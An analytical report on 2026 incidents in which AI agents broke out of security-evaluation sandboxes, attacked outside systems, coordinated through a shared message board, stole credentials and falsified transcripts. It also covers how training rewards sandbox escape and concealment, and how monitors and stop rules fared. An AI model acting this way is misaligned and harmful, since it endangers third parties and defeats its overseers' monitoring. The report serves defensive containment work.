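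The January model made a similar mistake. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the model never called its surroundings a simulation in its recorded reasoning, but treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of it. In five of the seven runs, then, a model was wrong about which systems it was allowed to attack, not about whether they were real. Helping it recognise the real internet would have done little in those five runs, because it also needed to know which systems it could touch.

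### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness complicates this further, because its effect depends on what the model suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues found it useful to separate the suspicion that the surrounding services are simulated from the suspicion that somebody is testing the model's alignment. The first can make a model more willing to do harm, because it thinks there are no victims, while the second can make it behave better, because it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

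Both appeared in a test with 100 simulated scenarios, each a security challenge with a stated target. AISI counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer models had low rates, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards. When they replayed the GitHub incident with Opus 5.5, the model didn't attack, and its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible alignment test than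 that of earlier Claude models.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the replies from its tools were fabricated. It might have attacked less on the real internet, where the replies would have been genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks went beyond the task's scope even inside a simulation.

Anthropic's own simulated exercises gave a similar ranking at the top but very different rates. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions than AISI did, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake.

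Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such results as important evidence, even though the models were correct and nobody was at risk. That seems right after the July incidents, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, where it was false. If a model behaves well only when it believes the victims are real, its safety depends on how well it can recognise real victims.

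Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI treats evaluation awareness as a limit on its sabotage tests of Claude models too. One response is to give more weight to a model's record in actual use. METR (2026) wrote in March that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident in its favourable conclusion about Opus 4.6. That was a sensible use of evidence, but an early version of the model had broken into a third party's system in January, and nobody discovered this until August. The break-in happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, though it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

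### Realistic tests and truthful labels

Evaluators have good reason to make an exercise realistic, because a security test with obvious props may misjudge what a model could do to a real company, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. But realism also removes the clues that a model would need to recognise the real internet if someone left it connected.

Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by truthfully telling the model that it is in an exercise, as any human competitor would know. This does little harm to a test of hacking ability, because the evaluator wants the model to try its hardest at the stated target. Telling the model would undermine a test of alignment, so there it is better to say nothing about whether the environment is real, as long as the enclosure is closed and the victims are simulated.

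A label also has to stay true, and an evaluator who writes "no internet" in a prompt may be describing a network that someone else configured or that has changed since anyone last checked it. None of the published accounts suggests that anyone meant to deceive the models about the connection, but what the models were told was false, and it gave them a reason to misread what they found.

Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access may do more damage than not mentioning access at all. If the model then reaches a public website, it has to decide whether the prompt is wrong or the website is simulated. Without the false statement, it would have no particular reason to doubt the site. In these incidents, wrongly concluding that the site was simulated let the models continue with the task.

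### Boundaries as instructions

In its guidance to outside evaluators, Anthropic recommends that every prompt state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also recommends phrasing the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

If an agent has been told in its prompt that no internet connection exists and then finds one by accident, it can resolve the contradiction by deciding that the connection is fake. An instruction not to use the internet creates no such contradiction, and it applies equally on a misconfigured network and a closed one.

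An evaluator can also keep a test realistic while forbidding the agent to touch any system that isn't on a list, because the rule doesn't reveal whether the other systems are real. The rule should permit only named hosts, services and accounts, so that it covers real and simulated systems alike. If it instead bans using "the internet", an agent that thinks it has found a simulated internet may decide that the ban doesn't apply. The evaluator should give exact addresses as well as names, or an agent like Opus 4.7 could still pick a real company whose name matches one on the list.

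There is reasonable evidence that this would help, but not that it would be enough. Anthropic doesn't report a direct comparison of the two wordings. In its experiments, Opus 4.7 stopped completely after a firm note, and Mythos 5 usually stopped right after a reminder. But Mythos 5's high rates of harmful behaviour in the simulated exercises came from tasks that stated a scope. Software could repeat the boundary throughout a long run, and ideally whenever the agent tries to contact something that isn't on the list, though software that can detect such an attempt could also block it.

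An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. Researchers replayed the internal research model's run and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The option was less effective once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, and the model then stopped within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The January model had tried to give up eight times, so a working exit command would probably have prevented that incident. However, a model with this option may abandon some tasks it could have solved, which would make it look less capable than it is.

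Better wording would probably have stopped some of the attacks in Anthropic's seven runs, but a reminder that works nine times out of ten still fails too often for an evaluation that runs thousands of times.

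## What changes when the contained program is being trained

During training, each run's score feeds into the next update, so if a way out of the sandbox raises the score, the model can learn to use it regularly. An evaluation doesn't update the model, however badly a run goes.

### Adaptation by authors and by training

A malware sample is usually finished before it reaches a sandbox. It can follow different branches its author wrote, and some bots download updates while they run, but the analysis itself doesn't rewrite the program. Malware authors adapt between releases, writing a new version when they learn that sandboxes are detecting the current one. They can speed this up by submitting drafts to public analysis services and revising them until they are no longer flagged. These submissions can also reveal how to recognise the services' sandboxes.

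That loop needs a person who wants to evade analysis and a way for information to get back to them. Analysts can slow it down by hiding their network addresses and putting less in their reports. In reinforcement learning, the developer deliberately supplies the feedback as a score after every run, and the learning algorithm does the revising, so evasion can develop without anyone wanting it. The developer can't withhold the feedback without ending the training, so much depends on which behaviour earns the score.

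*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a sandbox whose automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Such a scorer rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent can attempt a task by the intended route, which succeeds in 30% of attempts, or by using a leak in the sandbox, which succeeds in 90%. At first it uses the leak in one run out of 1,000. Suppose also that each route's share of runs in the next round of training equals its share of successes in the current round. If a share s of runs uses the leak, the next share is 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)), so the odds of using the leak triple every round.

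| Rounds of training | Runs that use the leak | Runs that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 7 | 69% | 71% |
| 9 | 95% | 87% |

The agent has become no better at the intended route, but a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress.

The example assumes that the scorer treats both kinds of success alike, that the two success rates stay fixed, and that runs don't affect each other. Its update is also much simpler than real training, which takes smaller and noisier steps, so the number of rounds means little, but the direction of the change is more reliable. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of feedback for three common training algorithms, including the group-relative method that Amazon uses. Once one strategy has an advantage, training makes it more common and suppresses its competitors.

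Another assumption is that the agent sometimes tries the leak. With 128 runs per update and a rate of one in 1,000, about 88% of the early updates would contain no run that used it, so the leak might go unnoticed for some time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested something similar with a game in which a familiar key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the models had seen the switch in one of every 23 decisions before RL, they learned to make it in nine of ten training runs with small groups. When the switch was rarer, RL made them stick more firmly to the key. But in one training run the agent never tried the hammer under a particular rule, and its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. An agent can evidently carry a habit from tasks where it was rewarded to tasks where the agent has never tried it.

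If the intended route never works, training reinforces use of the leak much more strongly, because every success comes from it. In a group of eight runs with one success, the group-relative method gives the successful run a weight of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38.

Behaviour can also spread when the reward doesn't depend on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

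Soubki and colleagues explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The change in how often a trait appears in a model's outputs equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training changed each output's probability. Traits that tend to accompany high rewards therefore become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures produce these changes.

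*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four games with built-in loopholes and found that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Rewarded probing at OpenAI

The same thing has happened in commercial training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but its interface couldn't set the time. The agent gained administrator rights in its environment, changed the time and was also rewarded.

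OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the July attack. OpenAI says that training reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model readier to use similar techniques in its evaluations. That effect is uncertain because the published chart covers only part of one training run, and OpenAI had tuned its monitor with hindsight. General gains in capability might also explain the increase in probing. The Decoder reports that METR recommends a stronger test, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

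The review also covered communication between agents that should have been working alone. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began when agents generalised from legitimate training in which they collaborate through an official tool.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board in July. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but a nearly impossible task is about as bad in training, because the intended route hardly ever leads to reward. Agents with more reasoning effort also tended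 to join the board more often, so difficulty isn't the only explanation.

The July runs were evaluations and didn't update the model. The attack wouldn't have earned a higher score either, since OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the answers that most of the agents already had. The relevant training came earlier. OpenAI says the research model was trained while agents could already reach the internet through the package mirror and leave each other notes there. The model then looked for similar opportunities in an evaluation where using them brought no reward.

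### What a reset leaves behind

A malware laboratory runs every sample on a clean image, and Potemkin kept infections apart. An AI developer can reset a sandbox just as easily, but a reset doesn't clear any storage the sandbox shares with others.

On 12 May an OpenAI agent needed a file that its task hadn't supplied, so it left a note in the package mirror asking for it. Agents in other runs found such notes, inferred that there were other agents, and began leaving their own. Each run started in a clean sandbox, but the notes stayed in the mirror, so one run could build on what another had learned.

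OpenAI's engineers inadvertently wiped the notes when they rebuilt the mirror in early July. Agents set up a new message board about two days later, and Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it by the end of 13 July. Some agents gathered information for the others by running experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The agents that retook the mirror on 19 July ran on a different model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

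The developer can fix this by giving each run its own storage and deleting it afterwards. Resetting the model loses more work, because the nearest equivalent to a clean image is an earlier saved copy of the model, and restoring it discards all the training since. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also changed the environments that had caused these habits, since the restored model could otherwise have relearned them.

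### One failure in 20,000 runs

Anthropic's first search for incidents found six runs with serious failures among about 141,000, or one in 23,500, which gives a rough idea of how rare such failures can be. At a rounded rate of one in 20,000, and if runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% in 20,000 runs and 99% in 100,000. A training job with 128 runs per update reaches 100,000 runs after about 780 updates. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 100,000 runs, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in ten million.

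The starting figure is uncertain, partly because four of the six runs attacked the same company during the same exercise. Counting those four as one event lowers the rate to about one in 47,000 and the chance of at least one failure in 20,000 runs to about 35%.

Those four runs show one way that runs can depend on each other. Runs that share a flaw tend to fail together. At the same average failure rate, a batch is then more likely to have no failures than if its runs were independent, but a batch that does have failures will tend to have many.

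With shared storage, a containment failure in one run makes failures in other runs more likely, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents passed on their methods. Even before any agent breaks containment, notes about failed attempts can save later agents from repeating them, so the first containment failure may come sooner than it would among independent runs.

Training connects runs even if they share no storage. When an update reinforces a failure, every run in the next batch uses a model that is slightly more likely to fail in the same way. A developer who measures a failure rate of one in 20,000 at the start of training can't assume that it still holds halfway through.

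### Eighty hackable environments

To find out whether rewarded cheating leads to more dangerous behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model to cheat, using 80 of its own RL environments. In each, either a model had hacked the reward during real training or a quality review had found that one could. The researchers then tested the model in simulated incidents, in which another language model imitated every tool's replies.

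The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to both the developer and outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

In September, Anthropic reported a simplified re-creation of the attack on Hugging Face. The task had no honest solution, and the exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). None of the eight production models tested, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, attacked it in any run.

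The before-and-after comparison makes this better evidence than OpenAI's chart, because Anthropic chose what to change. But it doesn't show how much rewarded cheating a model needs before it behaves like this. Every environment in the added training was hackable, a far higher proportion than in ordinary training. The tests were also simulations, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

Earlier work had pointed the same way. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to hack rewards on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, followed up on that study and, as its title suggests, found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production training.

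Anthropic's production training had contained flawed environments too. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repairing them. Only some of these would have rewarded cheating, since the figure covers every kind of problem. But the checks also missed some flawed environments, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

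### Penalties that may teach concealment

An obvious response is to subtract points when a monitor catches an agent breaking a rule. In the two-route example, suppose each detected violation loses the agent one point. The leak's average reward is then 0.9 minus the chance of detection, which is lower than the intended route's once the monitor catches more than 60% of violations.

That calculation treats all violations as equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that 90% of violations take a form the monitor always catches, and the other 10% take a form it always misses. The visible form now earns an average of −0.1, while the hidden form still earns 0.9. Training will suppress the visible form and reinforce the hidden one, so the number of detected violations will fall while the agent keeps using the leak.

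Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that if breaking a safety rule earns more on average than respecting it, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. Further training can then make them better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks that improving the monitor helps but leads to a contest in which even one loss for developers may be unacceptable. The argument is based on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and applies only where the agent can find a form of violation that the monitor misses.

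Some agents have tried to conceal cheating. In July, many of them expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Neither investigation establishes that penalties taught the agents to conceal cheating.

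Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks attempts to escape the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. For higher-risk training environments, Anthropic built a similar classifier but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic hasn't explained the modification. A developer could leave flagged runs out of the training update, so that they earn neither a reward nor a penalty. But undetected violations would still earn a reward, so some pressure to conceal them would remain. Fixing the environment so that the leak no longer earns a reward would remove that pressure.

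A similar worry applies to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train on this reasoning, because that could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. But this spring it found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of runs to train on the reasoning.

### Evidence that alignment training helps

Training can also teach an agent to stop when it can't complete a task. In the two-route example, the developer could add a third option, reporting that the task is impossible, and reward the agent whenever that report is true. This requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and an agent that earns rewards for giving up too easily may stop trying. Anthropic's solution is to deliberately block an existing task and reward the agent only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

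Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early environments of this kind, and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

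Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through RL and continued its training with a broader set of alignment environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more alignment training. The released model also improved on the starting point, which counts against the idea that RL always makes biased reasoning worse. In Mythos 5's own training, the share of episodes with mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late. Another model did the scoring, and each average comes from a small set of simulated runs, but comparing two versions trained from the same starting point gives fairly strong evidence that the extra alignment training helped.

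OpenAI has similar results from a different kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, 2026) describes rewarding models for beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health. The models also showed less reward hacking and deception in tests unrelated to health. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

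*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a model's tendency to please its grader, even against its developers' wishes, trended upward across a production RL run. It also suggests, as a hypothesis, that alignment training could teach such a model to satisfy the grader without changing its values. The upward trend may not be universal, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it.

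Baum raises the related possibility that an agent able to tell alignment training from ordinary tasks could learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. This may be less likely with Anthropic's blocked tasks than with exercises written specifically to test safety. Each blocked task is an altered copy of an ordinary one, so the agent has fewer signs that it will be rewarded for stopping.

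## Monitoring and stopping a run

Alignment training can make harmful behaviour rarer, but some runs will still go wrong, and the operator must notice and stop them before they do much damage. Malware analysts have spent years working on how to detect harmful behaviour. They have had less trouble stopping it, because most of their sandboxes end every run after a few minutes, whatever the sample is doing. By contrast, the agents in Anthropic's four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run.

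### Where to put the sensor

A monitoring program on the same machine as a malware sample can query the operating system to find out which programs are running and which files they have opened. Its records are easy to read because the operating system supplies the program and file names. But the malware may detect the monitor and withhold its harmful behavior, or gain enough control of the machine to alter the records.

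Analysts therefore moved their monitoring tools out of the machine. Ether, which Dinaburg and colleagues presented in 2008, has no component inside the Windows system it observes. It relies on processor features designed to support virtual machines. When the sample asks the operating system to do something, control passes briefly to the virtualisation layer, where Ether records the request before letting the machine continue. Ether can also interrupt the program after every instruction, which gives a complete trace but makes the program run far more slowly. Dinaburg and colleagues studied the tools used to disguise 25,000 recent malware samples, and report that Ether coped with tools that had defeated earlier analysers.

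A sensor below the operating system reads a computer's memory as a long row of numbers. To list the running programs, it needs the location of the program list in that version of Windows and the layout of each entry. Researchers call the difficulty of interpreting this raw data the semantic gap. If a Windows update changes the layout, somebody has to update the sensor. A network sensor, which is even further from the programs, can record that a machine sent a large file to an unfamiliar address, but not which program sent it or why, and encryption usually hides the contents.

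AI developers have an advantage over malware analysts when the model runs outside the sandbox, as at Amazon. The agent's commands and the replies then pass through a controlling program that can save them all, which gives the developer a record outside the sandbox that a person can read directly. But one command can start a program that runs for hours, and the record won't show everything that program does, so the developer still needs sensors on the host and the network.

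Those sensors also need protection from the agent. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. It doesn't report that the agents interfered with the sensors. But a monitoring system is not fully outside the environment it monitors if an agent can obtain the system's credentials from within that environment.

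### How the 2026 cases came to light

The operators learned of their agents' behaviour in very different ways, and the delays ranged from about a day to seven months.

| Case | First signal | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 26 May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No stop described | Two weeks after the first note on the board |
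| OpenAI, 27 June | Alert for a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | About a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package mirror |
| OpenAI, 4–5 July | The mirror failed, and an alert followed | Staff took the mirror offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Nine days after agents gained those rights |
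| OpenAI, 19 July | Alert for unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Staff began stopping the runs that day | 11 days after agents got back online, then 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stops |
| AISI, 28 July | Alert for unusual outgoing data | Staff ended all runs | Up to three days, then less than an hour |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Search of old transcripts, begun on 23 July | Staff stopped all cyber evaluations the same day | About three months for the earliest |
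| Anthropic, January run | Staff found missed transcripts in August | A wider search, and notice to the affected party | About seven months |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic found it in test logs | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | About ten weeks, then nine days |

The 28 September discovery date for the police tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and is less certain than the other dates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

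Outsiders' defences sometimes detected a problem before the AI developer did. Anthropic acknowledges that PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. Anthropic learned of the package only from its search in July. Hugging Face also detected its intruder before OpenAI did. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

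Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the agents' outside storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the network name of OpenAI's package mirror. Making the connection required both companies' records.

### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

The alert of 27 June mostly worked. It came about a day after the agents gained administrator rights, and the responders correctly worked out that an evaluation was using the package mirror as a message board and as a way through the network. But they failed to act on this and advised that the run could continue. Poor communication may have been part of the cause, since OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board on 5 and 6 July.

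Stopping the run on 27 June would have cut short about a week of activity inside the mirror, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible came from evaluations that resumed on 7 July, after staff had rebuilt the mirror. A pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what the agents were doing with the mirror and why.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. The first of these happened at 14:43, so a response as fast as AISI's would have come before all three. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because AISI had 122 runs of one exercise to examine, while OpenAI had a much larger system and its staff only later connected the alert with an evaluation.

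AISI was slow to detect the agents' unsanctioned actions. Its staff began reading the agent's record within minutes of the alert, but the agents had been taking these actions since 25 July. AISI explains that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Anthropic also responded quickly once it knew where to look, but it had found nothing for months. Before July, it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A sample of one run in ten, for example, would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs among the 141,006 in the July search. The software would then have had to recognise the run as serious.

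### What each kind of record can show

Network records are hard for an agent to change if it doesn't control the gateway. Staff can also use them without a theory about the agent's intentions. AISI's alert concerned data leaving through Tor, which was strange enough to investigate whatever the reason. But staff learned from the agent's own record of commands, not from the alert, that it had submitted malicious code to a public project. The firewall alerts in the Alibaba case also made sense only after the researchers matched them with their training records. A single form sent to a police website would be much harder to notice in network traffic.

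Host records show what changed on a machine. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised user account, new repositories, altered settings and plug-ins that could run commands. Together, these findings established that somebody had controlled the mirror, regardless of what the agents had written about it. The findings alone couldn't explain what use a message board would be to an agent trying to solve a security exercise.

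A model's written reasoning can provide that explanation. OpenAI found that its models wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive automated graders. Without that reasoning, an investigator might have mistaken the attempts for software faults. Before the incident, OpenAI had been monitoring such reasoning mainly in agents that its staff used for coding. The alerts of June and July came from ordinary security tools.

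An agent's written reasoning is good evidence of what to investigate, but weaker evidence that an action was harmless, because the agent produces it itself. A malware analyst would hesitate to rely on a sample's own account of its behaviour, and models don't always write down everything that affects their actions.

### Monitors tested on old transcripts

Anthropic ran several monitors over transcripts of its first three incidents to see what they would have caught. One was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for dangerous behaviour, followed by a second filter. Anthropic built it mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage but also intends it to catch unusually reckless actions.

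The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated as true Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. The commands and their results contained evidence of an attack, and when researchers removed the reasoning and left only these, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

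The run by the internal research model gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged it only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and did not flag the commands and results alone. Removing all reasoning would therefore have corrected the monitor's result in one case but made it miss this one. On these transcripts, running the monitor both with and without the reasoning and acting on either warning would have caught all three incidents, but it would take more compute and raise more false alarms.

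Anthropic also tested two safeguards from its products. Its cyber classifiers detect misuse for hacking, and the auto-mode classifier checks a coding agent's proposed actions before they run.

| Share of actions flagged or blocked | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged after the model described the harm |
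| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The cyber classifiers look best, since a single flagged turn ends the session. But they also flag the exercises themselves. With the instructions included, they stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, long before anything had gone wrong, which is why evaluators switch them off. Auto mode blocked too little with the internal research model, probably because its instructions were to allow normal activity in such exercises and the attack looked much like an exercise.

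A monitor for a hacking exercise has to permit an attack on one machine and forbid the same attack on another, so it must be able to distinguish permitted targets from other machines. Anthropic now tells outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise.

After the July incidents, Anthropic built live blocking monitors to detect attempts to leave a sandbox. Anthropic reports that, in the most relevant test, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these transcripts, but it doesn't give a percentage.

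All these results come from old transcripts or short replays rather than from stopping a new incident, and so do OpenAI's figures. In preliminary tests, its automatic reviewer for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it examined. OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

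Replays like these probably overstate how well the monitors work, because the people who built or adjusted them already knew what had happened. They also don't show how people would respond to an alert. An extra day's warning would have been very valuable if it had led to a stop, but the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' warning and didn't lead to one. A monitor that works on one kind of behaviour may miss another. In October, a month after reporting the good result for its blocking monitors, Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught behaviour like the false police tip.

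### Rules for stopping

Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations automatically ends a task when it detects aggressive probing of the sandbox or unexpected internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training partly to give itself time to deploy such real-time monitoring. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

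OpenAI's published rules focus on how quickly people must respond. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

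The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue the run. On 27 June, it would have required staff to pause, because they had already confirmed that agents were using the mirror in ways nobody had intended and couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. On 19 July, the same two deadlines would have brought a pause by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

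An agent can do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, live Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after Hugging Face's server first returned its internal settings. A deadline for people to respond can limit how far an attack spreads, but preventing that first theft would have required software that blocks the action.

Automatic stops are harder to tune for long runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and ends the run at the first flag. In a run of 1,881 actions, as long as Mythos 5's, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1,881, or about 85%. To keep that chance below 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 37,000. These figures assume the errors are independent, but real errors would probably cluster in unusual tasks. Even so, ending a run at the first flag makes most sense for events that are easy to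 identify.

Anthropic's seven runs should have had no internet traffic, so an alarm triggered by any outside connection could have ended each of them without anyone judging what the model believed. OpenAI's repairs include several independent controls that raise an alert when something tries to get around the network restrictions. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. It is adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal suspicious activity, and automated tests that check whether the alarms still work.

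Ambiguous behaviour needs a different rule, such as pausing the run for review after several warnings. If the run is part of training, the developer also has to decide how stopping it affects the reward, since a penalty may teach the model to hide the behaviour.

Stopping everything at once is difficult in a large organisation. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another version with a little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. It is now building tools that let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. The decision to restart was very important on 7 July, and OpenAI's new response plan will specify who can approve one.
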